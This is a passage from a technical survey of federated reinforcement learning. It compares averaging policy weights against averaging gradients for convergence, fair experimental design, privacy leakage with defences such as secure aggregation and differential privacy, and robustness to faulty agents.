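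In a single environment, the best action in a state doesn't depend on where the robot started. Jin and colleagues prove that it can when one policy has to work in several environments, because a robot's presence in a state is evidence of which environment it is in.

Their example works roughly as follows. A robot in a storeroom can press a button for a small penalty. In home B the button opens the door to a main room with large rewards, and in home A it does nothing. Robots can fall from the main room into the storeroom only in home A. If all robots start in the main room, any robot in the storeroom must be in home A, so the policy should never press the button. If they all start in the storeroom, half are in home B, so pressing is worthwhile.

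The best policy for the imaginary environment does not depend on the starting state, so QAvg cannot find the best policy in both cases. Whoever runs the federation has to decide which starting states matter.

Differences in rewards alone cause no such trouble. Labbi and colleagues show that when agents have identical dynamics, their shared problem is an ordinary one with the average reward, and some non-random policy solves it. But that policy may be useless to the agents. *CAESAR* (Mak, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes two agents choosing between the same two actions, which give rewards of −1 and +1 to one agent and +1 and −1 to the other. The averaged Q-values are zero, and so is the average reward of every shared policy, although each agent could earn 1 by itself.

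### Conflicting gradients and drifting weights

When environments differ, their policy gradients partly cancel under gradient averaging. The differences don't add bias, because the average is still the gradient of the average return.

Suppose the shared policy in the two-home example turns left 80% of the time. Turning left more often would help robot 1, and turning right more often would help robot 2. Robot 2 is often stuck, so it has much more to gain, and its gradient is 8.6 times as large. Gradient averaging therefore moves the policy towards the equal mix, which has a return of 81.8. If each robot instead takes its own first Adam step before the weights are averaged, the two steps have the same size and cancel, so the policy stays at 80%, with a return of 76.

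Weight averaging with several local steps adds client drift. In the analysis by Labbi and colleagues, the drift term is proportional to η²H(H − 1), where η is the learning rate and H is the number of local steps, so it is zero when H = 1 and shrinks as η decreases. A separate term depends on how much the agents' gradients differ and remains even when H = 1. This term reflects the compromise of sharing one policy, because Labbi and colleagues measure the shortfall against the return the agents would get if each had its own best policy.

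The bound on gradient differences grows like 1/(1−γ)³ for differences in dynamics and like 1/(1−γ)² for differences in rewards. With γ = 0.9, a difference in dynamics adds about ten times as much to the bound as a reward difference of the same size, because a change in dynamics alters where the robot goes and so every reward that follows.

But with Q-learning, even gradient averaging doesn't follow the gradient of the average return, so it ends with a return of 45 in the two-home example.

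### How long does federation help?

Zhang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning*, study a federated version of Sarsa with linear function approximation. They measure differences in dynamics by ε_p and in rewards by ε_r, and prove that the distance between the agents' own best weights is at most proportional to a weighted sum of the two. If the learning rate shrinks over T steps, the expected squared distance from the federated weights to any agent's own solution is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

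$$\frac{1}{NT} + (\epsilon_p+\epsilon_r)^2.$$

An agent that trains alone has an error of about 1/T, with no second term. Federation therefore helps until T reaches roughly 1/(ε_p + ε_r)². That is 100 steps times an unknown constant if the environments differ by 0.1 in total, and 10,000 steps times the same constant if they differ by 0.01. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents learn together first and then fine-tune the shared weights on their own data.

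Because Sarsa is on-policy, drift also changes the data an agent collects, which can increase the drift. The theorem limits this effect by requiring that a small change in the weights cause only a small change in the policy, which rules out always choosing the action with the highest value. The simulations used γ = 0.2, a horizon of little more than one step, so they provide little evidence about tasks that need planning.

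### Remedies that keep one policy

FedKL, which Xie and Song proposed before FedRAC, penalises the KL divergence between an agent's policy and the broadcast policy. PPO's limit on policy changes resets with every batch, but FedKL's penalty measures divergence from the same broadcast policy for the whole round.

The two homes from the FedRAC example show why penalizing the KL divergence from the broadcast policy can help. Turning left at the fork is worth 0.6 more than going forward in one home and 0.2 less in the other. With a penalty of strength β, each robot's best response adds its own difference in values, divided by β, to the broadcast policy's logit gap between the two actions. The robots add 0.6/β and −0.2/β, which average to 0.2/β. A single learner using the average values would add the same amount, because those values differ by 0.2.

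In this case, the penalty removes the drift no matter how many local steps the robots take. The argument assumes that the policy is a table of logits and that choices have no later consequences, so it is only a rough guide for deep networks. Zhang and colleagues also note that the 2023 analysis by Xie and Song shows no linear speedup. In the robot navigation experiments of Tun and colleagues, a related penalty on changes in the policy's actions did slightly worse than plain FedAvg.

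Momentum reduces drift by making the agents' steps more alike. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Momentum for the Win*, mix each local gradient with the average direction u from the previous round. In its simplest form, a local step uses

$$\alpha\,g_i + (1-\alpha)\,u.$$

In the earlier example with two agents and a joint optimum at 3, FedAvg with ten local steps and η = 0.1 settles at 2.39. Adding momentum with α = 0.1 moves this to 2.93, because u is zero at that point and each agent's own gradient has a tenth of the weight. A learning rate ten times smaller would give the same result, so the example shows how momentum reduces bias but not that it saves time.

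Their methods also reduce noise. One of them computes gradients from the same trips at both the local and the broadcast weights, using importance ratios to correct for the change in policy, and adds the difference between the two gradients to the average direction. According to Labbi and colleagues' comparison, bringing the squared gradient below ε takes rounds proportional to 1/ε and trips per agent proportional to 1/(Nε^{3/2}). The guarantee holds however much the environments differ, but a small gradient doesn't imply a good policy. In the two-home example, a robot that is almost certain to turn left has a gradient close to zero and a return of about 45.

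Other remedies change what the server averages or when it averages. FedDIA gives larger coefficients to robots that improve in difficult environments, and FedRAC has actors learn from a shared critic. Labbi and colleagues suggest applying corrections like SCAFFOLD's to policy gradients in future work.

### Shared layers and private heads

None of these methods helps when even the best shared policy is poor. The agents then need different policies, though they can still share part of what they learn.

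Jin and colleagues give each agent a short private vector that the network treats as part of the state, and the agents average everything else. The network can use the vector to identify its environment, so one set of shared weights can produce a different policy for each agent. An agent in a new environment only has to learn the vector. In their tests on simulated control tasks, adjusting only the vector worked better than adjusting the vector and the network together.

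*Personalised* federated learning can also keep the last layer private. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* tests this with six copies of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three joints. Each copy has an action map that changes which policy output controls which joint and multiplies the torques by a constant. In one setting all six maps differed, and in the other there were only two maps, each shared by three copies.

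All the agents trained with PPO. In the shared-trunk method, the server averaged the two hidden layers, and each agent kept its own output layers and level of random exploration. FedAvg averaged all of these. The table compares returns after 400,000 steps per agent, averaged over three runs. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Ratio of returns | Six different action maps | Two action maps |
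|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk to training alone | 2.63 | 2.04 |
| Shared trunk to FedAvg | 3.78 | 1.40 |
| FedAvg to training alone | 0.70 | 1.46 |

FedAvg still did better than training alone with two maps, but it did worse with six because the same output had to drive different joints on different robots. Sharing only the network's trunk helped in both settings and made the messages slightly smaller.

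The test suits the method unusually well because an output layer can undo a reordering of the joints by reordering its own rows, whereas a difference in friction or leg length may affect every layer. All three methods used the same training settings without separate tuning, and three runs are few for PPO.

The researchers also froze the trained trunk and trained only new output layers, which contain 1,031 of the network's 69,895 parameters. On ordinary Hopper, this network reached a return of 1,328, against 245 for a network trained from scratch with the same new experience. But the six training maps included the normal joint order, so the trunk had already seen a similar task. With torques scaled below the range used in training, the frozen-trunk network reached 701 and the one trained from scratch reached 200. In both cases, training the whole network from the same starting point helped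 less than training only the output layers.

The paper's theory covers a simpler method with a linear critic. It shows that with N agents, the error falls like 1/√(NT) over T rounds, but the result assumes that each agent collects N² steps per round. For a fixed amount of experience per agent, the bound gets worse as N grows, so the theory shows a speedup in rounds but not in samples.

Agents can also keep separate models and average only with similar agents. In CAESAR, the server doesn't know which agents have the same environment, so it compares their Q-tables every few steps. If two tables are becoming more alike, the server becomes more likely to average them. It also screens out agents that perform worse, since a table from the same environment can still be poor. Mak and colleagues report that this method improved learning in small grid tasks.

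Sharing critics while keeping actors private avoids a common policy, but averaging the critics can still distort their forecasts. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) studies critics that predict the whole range of possible returns. Suppose one robot always earns 10, while another earns 10 in nine cases out of ten and −50 after an accident. Ranking each robot's forecast returns from worst to best and averaging them rank by rank gives −20 for the worst tenth, which is too pessimistic for the first robot and too optimistic for the second. The proposed method therefore keeps each agent's averaged critic close to a reference built from that agent's recent forecasts, with extra emphasis on bad outcomes. Millard and colleagues report fewer accidents in a simulated highway task and in two simpler ones.

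### Agents that share one world

The analyses above assume that each environment stays fixed while its agent learns. If several agents act in one world, each agent's environment includes the others' policies, so it changes whenever they learn.

Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and both get a reward of 1 if exactly one goes. Robot i goes with probability $p_i$. Robot 1's expected reward is 1 − p₂ if it goes and p₂ if it waits, so its best action depends on what robot 2 has learned. If one robot learns to go and the other to wait, with logit gaps of 4 and −4, they succeed 96% of the time. Averaging their weights gives both a logit gap of 0, and success falls to 50%. If both robots have the same sensor readings, no shared policy can do better, because two copies succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. An input that distinguishes the robots, such as which one is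 closer to the door, removes this limit.

Even when the same policy is best for all agents, they can overshoot by learning at the same time. If both robots go with probability 0.6, each gets more reward on average by waiting. If they take many local steps using trips from that policy, both may end up going only 10% of the time, and the success rate falls from 48% to 18%. Importance ratios correct for a robot's own change in behaviour but not for the other robot's. Old trips in a replay memory don't reflect the other robot's change either.

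Millard and colleagues note that methods which limit policy changes lose some of their guarantees when other agents are learning, and that newer variants have agents update one after another. At the doorway, robot 1 could first learn to wait, and robot 2 would then find that it does better by going. Averaging their weights would undo this.

Gradient averaging with one local step works better here if the robots share the reward. At a common probability p, each robot's gradient is proportional to 1 − 2p, so the average moves both towards p = ½, the best shared policy. If each robot is rewarded only for its own passage, its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, which is positive for every p below 1, so both learn to always go and neither gets through. In the traffic experiment of Xu and colleagues, the reward was the average speed of all 14 cars, so letting others pass could raise a learning car's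 reward. The problem is milder when agents influence each other mostly in one direction, as in a line of vehicles where each mainly affects those behind it.

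## Which performs better in direct comparisons?

The available experiments don't settle whether reinforcement learning agents do better by averaging weights or gradients. In the most direct test, a study of vehicle platoons, Boin and colleagues concluded that averaging weights works better. The two methods tied in one arrangement, and averaging weights clearly won in the other. But in that second arrangement, the methods differed in much more than what the vehicles averaged.

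### Vehicles in a platoon

A platoon is a line of self-driving vehicles, each following the one ahead. In the simulation, the leader accelerates and brakes at random, and each vehicle behind it has its own DDPG agent, which sets the vehicle's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The agent observes the error in its vehicle's distance to the one ahead, the difference in speed between the two, and the acceleration of each. The reward penalises distance error, speed difference, strong use of the controls and jerky driving, with distance error penalised most heavily. It is always zero or negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

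Boin and colleagues tested two arrangements. In the first, two platoons of two vehicles trained at the same time, and vehicles in the same position averaged their gradients or weights across platoons. In the second, the rear vehicle in a platoon averaged its gradients or weights with those of the vehicle in front, but the front vehicle did not use the rear vehicle's. The team trained each variant with four random seeds and tested every result on a single 60-second simulated drive.

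| Arrangement | Averaged | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across platoons | Nothing | −3.73 | −2.89 | −4.69 | −3.38 | −3.67 | 0.66 |
| Across platoons | Gradients | −2.79 | −2.81 | −3.05 | −2.76 | −2.85 | 0.11 |
| Across platoons | Weights | −2.64 | −2.88 | −2.92 | −2.93 | −2.84 | 0.12 |
| Within a platoon | Nothing | −3.84 | −3.40 | −3.29 | −3.21 | −3.44 | 0.24 |
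| Within a platoon | Gradients | −2.85 | −8.05 | −4.23 | −2.99 | −4.53 | 2.10 |
| Within a platoon | Weights | −2.56 | −2.60 | −2.68 | −2.75 | −2.65 | 0.07 |

Across platoons, both kinds of sharing beat training alone with every seed, but the difference between averaging weights and averaging gradients is noise. Their means differ by 0.01, less than a tenth of either standard deviation, and each method did better with two of the four seeds. By comparison, the means of the two groups of vehicles that trained alone differ by 0.23, even though they faced the same task. Averaging weights had slightly better learning curves, with rewards that rose faster and varied less between seeds.

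Within a platoon, the difference is unlikely to be noise. All four runs that averaged weights scored better than all four that averaged gradients. If the two methods were equally good, such a complete separation, in either direction, would occur only about 3% of the time. The gradient run that scored −8.05 accounts for much of the difference in means. Without it, the mean for gradient averaging is −3.36, about the same as training alone and still well behind weight averaging.

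The settings differed between methods as well:

| Arrangement | Averaged | Time between averagings | Averagings per training episode | Share of episodes with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across platoons | Gradients | 0.1 s | 600 | 80% |
| Across platoons | Weights | 30 s | 2 | 100% |
| Within a platoon | Gradients | 0.4 s | 150 | 50% |
| Within a platoon | Weights | 0.1 s | 600 | 100% |

Over the whole of training, the vehicles that shared gradients across platoons averaged 240 times as often as those that shared weights. The tie is therefore a good result for weight averaging, which earned the same reward with far fewer messages. Within a platoon, the vehicles that shared weights averaged eight times as often as those that shared gradients, which trained alone for the second half of the episodes.

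In the published pseudocode, a vehicle trains locally only at time steps without averaging. But the vehicles that shared weights within a platoon averaged at every time step, so under that rule they would never have trained. The program that produced the results must have worked differently, so the number of local steps it ran between averagings is unclear.

The one-way averaging also changes what the experiment measures. If the rear vehicle takes the plain average of its own weights and the front vehicle's, each averaging halves the difference between the two networks. After ten averagings, or one second of driving, less than 0.1% of the original difference remains, so the rear vehicle is driving with nearly a copy of the front vehicle's network. This works well because the two vehicles have almost the same task and, as Boin and colleagues note, the front one learns it first.

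Gradient averaging helps the rear vehicle much less than weight averaging does. The two vehicles' networks start from different random weights, and averaging gradients never makes those weights equal, so the front vehicle's gradients can be wrong for the rear vehicle's network. The comparison within a platoon is closer to a test of copying a better-trained network against using its gradients than to a test of FedAvg against FedSGD. A third variant, in which the rear vehicle downloads the front vehicle's finished network once, would have shown whether repeated averaging contributed anything.

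Across platoons, gradient averaging did as well as weight averaging despite different starting weights. The vehicles learned alone for the last fifth of training, which may have repaired some of the damage from those differences. A run with identical starting weights would have been an easy way to test this.

Boin and colleagues also compared weight averaging within a platoon to training alone in longer platoons, but did not test gradient averaging there. With three vehicles, weight averaging scored −3.54 and training alone scored −3.55, another tie. With five, the scores were −4.08 and −5.93. With four, they were −3.73 and −35.02, but the second figure includes one run that scored −123.58, and the other three average −5.50. Sharing seems to help more in longer platoons, where the rear vehicles otherwise have to wait for those in front to settle down.

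### Three pendulums

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained three agents on physical machines in *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Training Control Policies on Multiple IoT Devices*. Each agent controlled a motor that turned an arm left or right, and had to keep a rod hinged to the arm's end upright. It earned 1 point for every time step the rod stayed within 7.5 degrees of vertical, and the attempt ended when the rod fell further. An agent had finished learning when its average score over the last ten attempts, weighted toward recent ones, reached 2,450.

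The agents trained with PPO and shared both gradients and weights. After every attempt, each agent made its own updates and sent the gradient of its actor to a server, which averaged the gradients. Each agent then applied the average as one more update. When an agent finished learning, the server copied its actor's weights to the agents that were still learning.

Trained alone, two of the agents needed about 820 attempts each and the third needed 571. With both kinds of sharing, all three finished after about 300. Two agents' scores jumped at attempt 287, when they received the third agent's finished weights. They still needed a few more attempts because the machines were not identical. When Lim and colleagues applied the same 100 pushes to each machine, the motors' movements had correlations of only 0.75 to 0.86 between machines.

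The agents always used both kinds of sharing together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Judging by the results of training alone, if the agents had shared only finished weights, the first copy would have become available after 571 attempts. The other two agents would have finished soon afterwards, saving up to 250 attempts each. Copying can't explain why the first agent finished after 287 attempts, since that agent had received no weights from anyone. Gradient averaging may account for that part of the gain, but so may luck, because the comparison appears to rest on a single training run of each kind.

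Repeated runs support only the combination. Over five runs each, three agents learned about 38% faster than two. Counting attempts also hides some of the experience the agents used, since a beginner's attempt lasts a moment while a skilled agent's lasts thousands of time steps.

As in the platoon experiment, the agents applied the shared gradients to separate networks, so this was not a test of FedSGD either.

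### One local step against several

Some experiments compare the two methods implicitly. With plain gradient steps, averaging weights after one local step (H = 1) is equivalent to averaging gradients, so any study that compares one local step with several also compares gradient averaging with weight averaging.

The traffic experiment of Xu and colleagues is the clearest case. Gradient averaging outperformed taking 10 or 15 local steps between uploads for the same number of updates, but its cars uploaded 10 to 15 times as often. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of frequent communication, but not which method performs better with the same amount of communication.

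By contrast, softmax policies in the small windy grids of Jin and colleagues earned slightly more reward with four local steps per round than with one.

Recent experiments mostly compare ways of averaging weights. Tun and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the coefficients for averaging weights among navigating robots. Labbi and colleagues compared federated policy gradients with federated Q-learning, using four runs per setting and up to 50 agents, but in both methods the agents average weights after several local steps. *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (2026) compares five rules for agents that manage small power grids. The best rule lowered an agent's influence if it broke operating limits, and a rule that favoured agents with high rewards came second, well ahead of FedAvg. In Tun and colleagues' robot experiments,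 however, favouring high returns did worse than FedAvg. Since the ranking of two weight-averaging rules can change between tasks, results from a single task can't show whether averaging weights or gradients is better in general.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test has to separate the choice between weights and gradients from everything that tends to come with it. Suppose ten agents share a policy of 100,000 weights and each can collect 1,000 batches of experience. At least three methods should compete:

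| Method | Batches per agent | Rounds | Upload per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient averaging after every batch | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 MB |
| Weight averaging after ten local steps | 1,000 | 100 | 40 MB |
| Gradient averaging after every ten batches | 1,000 | 100 | 40 MB |

Experiments often include only the first two, which use equal amounts of experience but very different amounts of traffic. The third uses the same amount of experience and traffic as weight averaging. Each agent computes ten gradients at the weights it received, averages them and uploads the result once. *High-Probability Convergence of SGD via Batched Updates* (2026) analyses this idea for ordinary federated learning and proves that the number of rounds needs to grow only logarithmically. The method has an extra advantage in reinforcement learning because the agents collect all ten batches with the policy whose gradient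 they are estimating, but they can't improve that policy until the round ends.

When total experience is held equal, taking more local steps sometimes doesn't reduce performance. *HO-FL* (2026) tested a federated method for devices of unequal power with 1, 5 and 10 local steps per round, cutting the number of rounds from 800 to 160 to 80 so that the total stayed at 76,800 training examples. Accuracy was 86.5%, 86.4% and 86.6%, averaged over three runs. This was a supervised language task with evenly shuffled data, where the agents' copies of the model are unlikely to drift far apart, so robots in different homes would be a harder test.

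Results should also be plotted against more than one measure of resource use, because the choice of measure can change which method is ahead. In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon, 2026), eight agents in small grids with different goals learned a shared starting policy, which each agent then adapted to its own goal with one gradient step. An exact version of the method needed 30 trips per local step, and a simpler version that ignores second derivatives needed 20. The exact version was ahead after equal numbers of rounds, but the simpler one was marginally ahead, at 0.73 against 0.71, when each agent had made 8,000 trips. The exact version reached 0.79 only after more trips. For traffic, Lan plots reward against the number of bytes each agent has transmitted, which would also suit a comparison of weights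 and gradients. Experience is best counted in time steps.

All agents should start from the same weights, and those that average gradients should also keep the same optimiser state. Otherwise the experiment mixes the effect of averaging gradients with the effect of applying them to mismatched networks.

Each method also needs its own learning rate. In the earlier example of two agents whose joint optimum is 3, a learning rate of 0.1 makes gradient averaging look slower than weight averaging with ten local steps. With a learning rate of 0.5, however, gradient averaging reaches 3 in a single round, because the gradient of the average loss is 2(θ − 3). In a model with many weights, no single rate works this well in every direction, but a rate that suits small, noisy batches will often be too low for batches ten times as large. Boin and colleagues used the same learning rates for all their variants.

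Tuning can favour the more complicated method, though. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) lists the settings for DiLoCo, the weight-averaging method with a server optimiser. Besides the number of copies, these are an inner learning rate, an outer learning rate and the number of local steps, whereas ordinary gradient averaging has only a learning rate. Trying every combination of five values per setting takes 5 runs for gradient averaging and 125 for DiLoCo, and the best of 125 noisy runs will look good partly by chance. Researchers should therefore give both methods the same number of tuning runs and rerun the chosen settings with new seeds.

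How many seeds are enough depends on the size of the difference that matters. A common rule of thumb is that detecting a difference δ with 80% probability takes about

$$\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Across platoons, σ was about 0.13 after a correction for the small number of runs. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 30 runs of each method, and a true difference of 0.01 would take nearly 3,000. With four runs, Boin and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more.

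A mean and a standard deviation can also mislead when some runs fail completely. In a second experiment by Beikmohammadi and colleagues, in which a neural network learned to steer towards a goal, six of ten runs with one setting scored at least 1.5 and the other four scored at most 0.95. Since hardly any run was near the average, they reported the median and plotted every run. The results for gradient averaging within a platoon, where one run scored −8.05, should be reported the same way. Occasional bad failures matter for a real vehicle, but four runs are too few to estimate how often they happen. Testing each run with a single drive adds more noise. Beikmohammadi and colleagues avoided this in their grids by calculating the expected return exactly, and in larger tasks researchers can average over many test episodes.

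The number of agents can decide the outcome as well. In the analysis by Beikmohammadi and colleagues, which includes ordinary federated policy gradients as a special case, the number of rounds needed to bring the average squared gradient below ε is, apart from constants,

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{N\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(one local step)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{3/2}}\ \text{(about } 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{local steps)}.$$

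With ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, weight averaging with ten local steps needs 1,000 rounds regardless of the number of agents. Gradient averaging needs 5,100 rounds with 2 agents, 1,100 with 10 and 200 with 100, because averaging over more agents reduces the noise in the gradient. These are upper bounds, and the real constants could greatly change the number of agents at which gradient averaging starts to need fewer rounds. The bounds still suggest that an experiment with two agents per average, like the one with platoons, is weak evidence about a fleet of a hundred.

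## Which is safer against leaks and faulty agents?

Neither method alone keeps an agent's experience secret. Weight averaging over many local steps makes that experience harder to reconstruct, while gradient averaging makes faulty agents easier to spot. Protections exist against both leaks and faults, but they interfere with each other.

### What an upload reveals

If each agent takes one plain gradient step per round and the server knows the learning rate, the server can recover an agent's gradient exactly as $g_i = (\theta-\theta_i)/\eta$, so sending weights is no more private than sending gradients.

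A server can recover an agent's data from an uploaded gradient. Suppose a unit in a network's first layer computes z = wᵀs + b from sensor readings s. The gradient for w is e·s and the gradient for b is e, where e is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. With readings of 0.5 and 2 and e = −0.4, the agent uploads −0.2 and −0.8 for w and −0.4 for b. Dividing the first two numbers by the third recovers the readings. A larger batch adds up the contributions of many readings, which a single division can't separate. Q-tables are easier to read because only the entries an agent has visited change, so the server can see where a robot has been.

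For larger networks and batches, attackers use *gradient inversion*. They guess the data, compute its gradient, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the real one. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) applies this to the gradients of value functions. Reinforcement learning makes the search ambiguous, because the gradient depends on the reward and the next state only through the target. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.2 and a next state with value 1.5 give a target of 1.55, and so do a reward of 0.65 and a next state with value 1. The attack therefore favours guesses with familiar states, plausible rewards and transitions that fit a learned model of the environment. It assumes that the attacker knows 0.3% of the training data.

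On Hopper, the one-legged robot, states reconstructed from the gradient of a single time step had a mean squared error of about 0.000001, and those from a batch of ten had about 0.0003. On the video game Pong, batches of more than three often produced only noise. The cars of Xu and colleagues computed each gradient from 256 time steps, far more than in these tests, so these results show that leaks are possible but are weak evidence about ordinary training.

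When an agent takes several local steps, the server sees only its starting and final weights. The evidence on how well this protects the data comes from supervised learning. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, reconstruct the data by guessing a curve between those two sets of weights and matching the average gradient at seven points along it. On small colour photographs, their reconstructions were off by roughly 5% of the brightness range after 100 local steps and 7% after 250, compared with 18% and 24% for an attack designed for a single step. Local steps therefore make the data harder to reconstruct, but much of the protection disappears when the attack accounts for them. *No More Guessing* (2026) reports a similar result for tables of personal records. Local steps led the attack to "recover" some records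 that didn't exist, but in most settings these made up less than 20% of the total.

Those clients trained repeatedly on the same images or records. If an on-policy agent collects new trips for every local step, the attacker would have to reconstruct H different batches from one upload, which should be harder. An agent that makes many PPO updates from one batch is closer to the supervised case.

### What a trained policy reveals

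Local steps also have an opposite effect, because they adapt the policy to the agent's own environment, and a policy can reveal where it trained. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that a robot in a small grid world kept walking around obstacles after the obstacles were removed. They used this habit to recover floor plans. Their program generated candidate maps, trained a policy on each, and kept and recombined the maps whose policies behaved most like the target policy. The average recovery rate was 95.83% for policies trained with policy gradients.

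The attacker could only query the policy, but knew its possible states, its actions and its reward function. Each robot had also trained on a single map. Pan and colleagues expect policies trained in many environments to leak less, which suggests that one robot's upload reveals more than the average of a hundred uploads. A server that receives weights after many local steps gets a policy fitted to one home and can run and test it.

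Attackers can also try to work out whether a particular trip was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) did this on three simulated robot tasks, using only the trained policy's behaviour. Accuracy was more than 84% for single trajectories and more than 97% for groups of them. Agents that had earned more reward during training leaked more. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found substantial leaks of this kind in robot models that take camera images and spoken or written instructions. Every agent in a federation receives the global model, so hiding the uploads from the server does not prevent these attacks.

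### Hiding each update in a sum

*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn the sum of the uploads and nothing else about them. In one common design, each pair of agents agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Suppose three agents want to send 3, 5 and 1. Agents 1 and 2 share the number 40, agents 1 and 3 share −25, and agents 2 and 3 share 10. The agents then send

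$$3+40-25=18,\qquad 5-40+10=-25,\qquad 1+25-10=16.$$

The messages reveal nothing useful one by one, but they add up to 9, the correct sum.

This works equally well for gradients and weights, because the server needs only a sum in either case. Each agent multiplies its upload by its coefficient before hiding it. But the server must wait for a group of agents, so the method doesn't suit AFedPG, which applies each gradient as it arrives. If an agent drops out midway, its partners' secret numbers no longer cancel, and the group needs a way to remove them.

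The sum can still leak information. It resembles the gradient of one large batch, which is harder to invert than a single agent's gradient. But in a federation of two, either agent can subtract its own contribution from the sum and see the other's.

### Clipping and noise

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn from the trained model. It requires that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any outcome:

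$$\Pr[\text{model}\in E \mid D] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}}\,\Pr[\text{model}\in E \mid D'] + \delta.$$

Here D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's data, E is any set of possible models, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The *privacy budget* $\varepsilon_{\text{priv}}$ sets the strength of the guarantee. Apart from δ, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely with a budget of 1, and at most about 3,000 times as likely with a budget of 8.

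Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, make PPO differentially private in two steps. They first *clip* each user's update to a maximum length S, so that no single user can move the policy far. They then average the updates of N users and add random noise with standard deviation zS/N to every weight, where a larger z gives more privacy. With clipping in place, they no longer needed PPO's own limit on changes in action probabilities.

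Noise hurts large networks most. With 100 users, z = 1 and 100,000 weights, the noise vector is about 3.2S long, while the averaged update is at most S long. The table gives final returns, with z in brackets.

| Task | PPO without privacy | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 493 | 496 (1) | 376 (3) |
| Half cheetah | 2,106 | 1,549 (0.05) | 1,328 (0.1) |
| Hopper | 2,208 | 645 (0.05) | 809 (0.1) |
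| Insulin dosing, first version | 79 | 110 (0.1) | 17 (0.5) |
| Insulin dosing, second version | 100 | 21 (0.1) | −25 (0.5) |

In Rio and colleagues' dosing experiments, the two noise levels correspond to privacy budgets of about 38 and 8. The first is too large to guarantee much privacy, and with the second, the average return fell sharply in both versions. They describe the effect of the noise as limited, and the results do vary widely between runs.

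He and Anle found a similar conflict when they added noise directly to gradients. On Hopper, raising the noise variance from almost zero to 0.01 cut the share of actions their attack recovered from 81% to 10%, but it also cut the policy's return from 95.5 to 35.

Taking several local steps works well with differential privacy. Rio and colleagues let the learner make several updates from one user's data without weakening the privacy guarantee, because they clip only the total change. Each of their users contributes only once, but a household robot contributes in every round and uses up some of its privacy budget each time. For the same overall guarantee, a robot that uploads 100 times instead of 1,000 needs roughly a third as much noise per upload, relative to S. This reduction is partly offset because a round of local training moves the weights further than one gradient step does, so either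 S has to be larger or clipping discards more of the change.

Rio and colleagues' system adds the noise after averaging, so users have to trust it with their data. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (2026) studies *local* differential privacy, in which each user adds noise before sending anything. With 100 agents, the average then contains ten times as much noise. Secure aggregation avoids most of this extra noise. Each agent adds only a tenth of the full noise, and the server sees only the sum, where the noise adds up to the full amount.

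### How one agent can ruin an average

A broken sensor, a software error or an attacker can make an agent send arbitrary values. Researchers call such agents *Byzantine*. Attackers can also poison a federation indirectly by corrupting what an honest agent observes.

Suppose five agents send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1,000. The mean is 200.8, although four of the five values are near 1. The median is 1.0. A *trimmed mean*, which here drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives 1.03. If the faulty agent sent a billion instead, the median and trimmed mean would not change.

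Robust rules can give the wrong update when agents differ without being faulty. If three homes produce a gradient of −1 and two produce a gradient of 5, the mean is 1.4, which is the right direction for the average return. The median is −1, the same as it would be without the two unusual homes. The rule treats a distant value the same way whether it comes from a faulty robot or from a working robot in an unusual home.

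Honest uploads therefore need to be close together. With gradient averaging, all agents compute their gradients at the same weights, and honest gradients differ mainly because of noise, which larger batches reduce. With several local steps, client drift spreads honest uploads further apart, which makes a faulty agent harder to detect.

### Filtering gradients with FedPG-BR

FedPG-BR, which Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, introduced, builds on gradient averaging. It assumes that fewer than half of the agents are faulty, and that a gradient from one trajectory never differs from the true gradient by more than a known distance σ. A round runs as follows:

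1. The server broadcasts the policy. Each agent collects B trajectories with it and uploads the average gradient.
2. The server finds the gradients that lie within a certain radius of more than half of all the gradients. Among these, it picks the one closest to their mean.
3. It discards every gradient outside the same radius of the one it picked. If too few remain, it repeats steps 2 and 3 with a radius of 2σ, which is certain to keep all honest agents.
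4. It averages the remaining gradients to get μ.
5. It then makes several updates by itself, each with a few new trajectories of its own.

Averaging over B trajectories brings the honest agents' gradients closer together, so the first radius can be smaller than 2σ. With ten agents, 100 trajectories each and a 0.01% allowance for error, the radius is about σ. A faulty gradient that passes the filter is at most 3σ from the true one.

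The updates in step 5 use *variance reduction*. For a trajectory τ collected with the server's current weights θ, the update direction is

$$v = g(\tau\mid\theta) - \omega\,g(\tau\mid\theta_0) + \mu,$$

where θ₀ are the broadcast weights and ω is an importance ratio. As in Fed-DVR-Q, much of the noise in the two terms cancels, and μ supplies a precise starting point.

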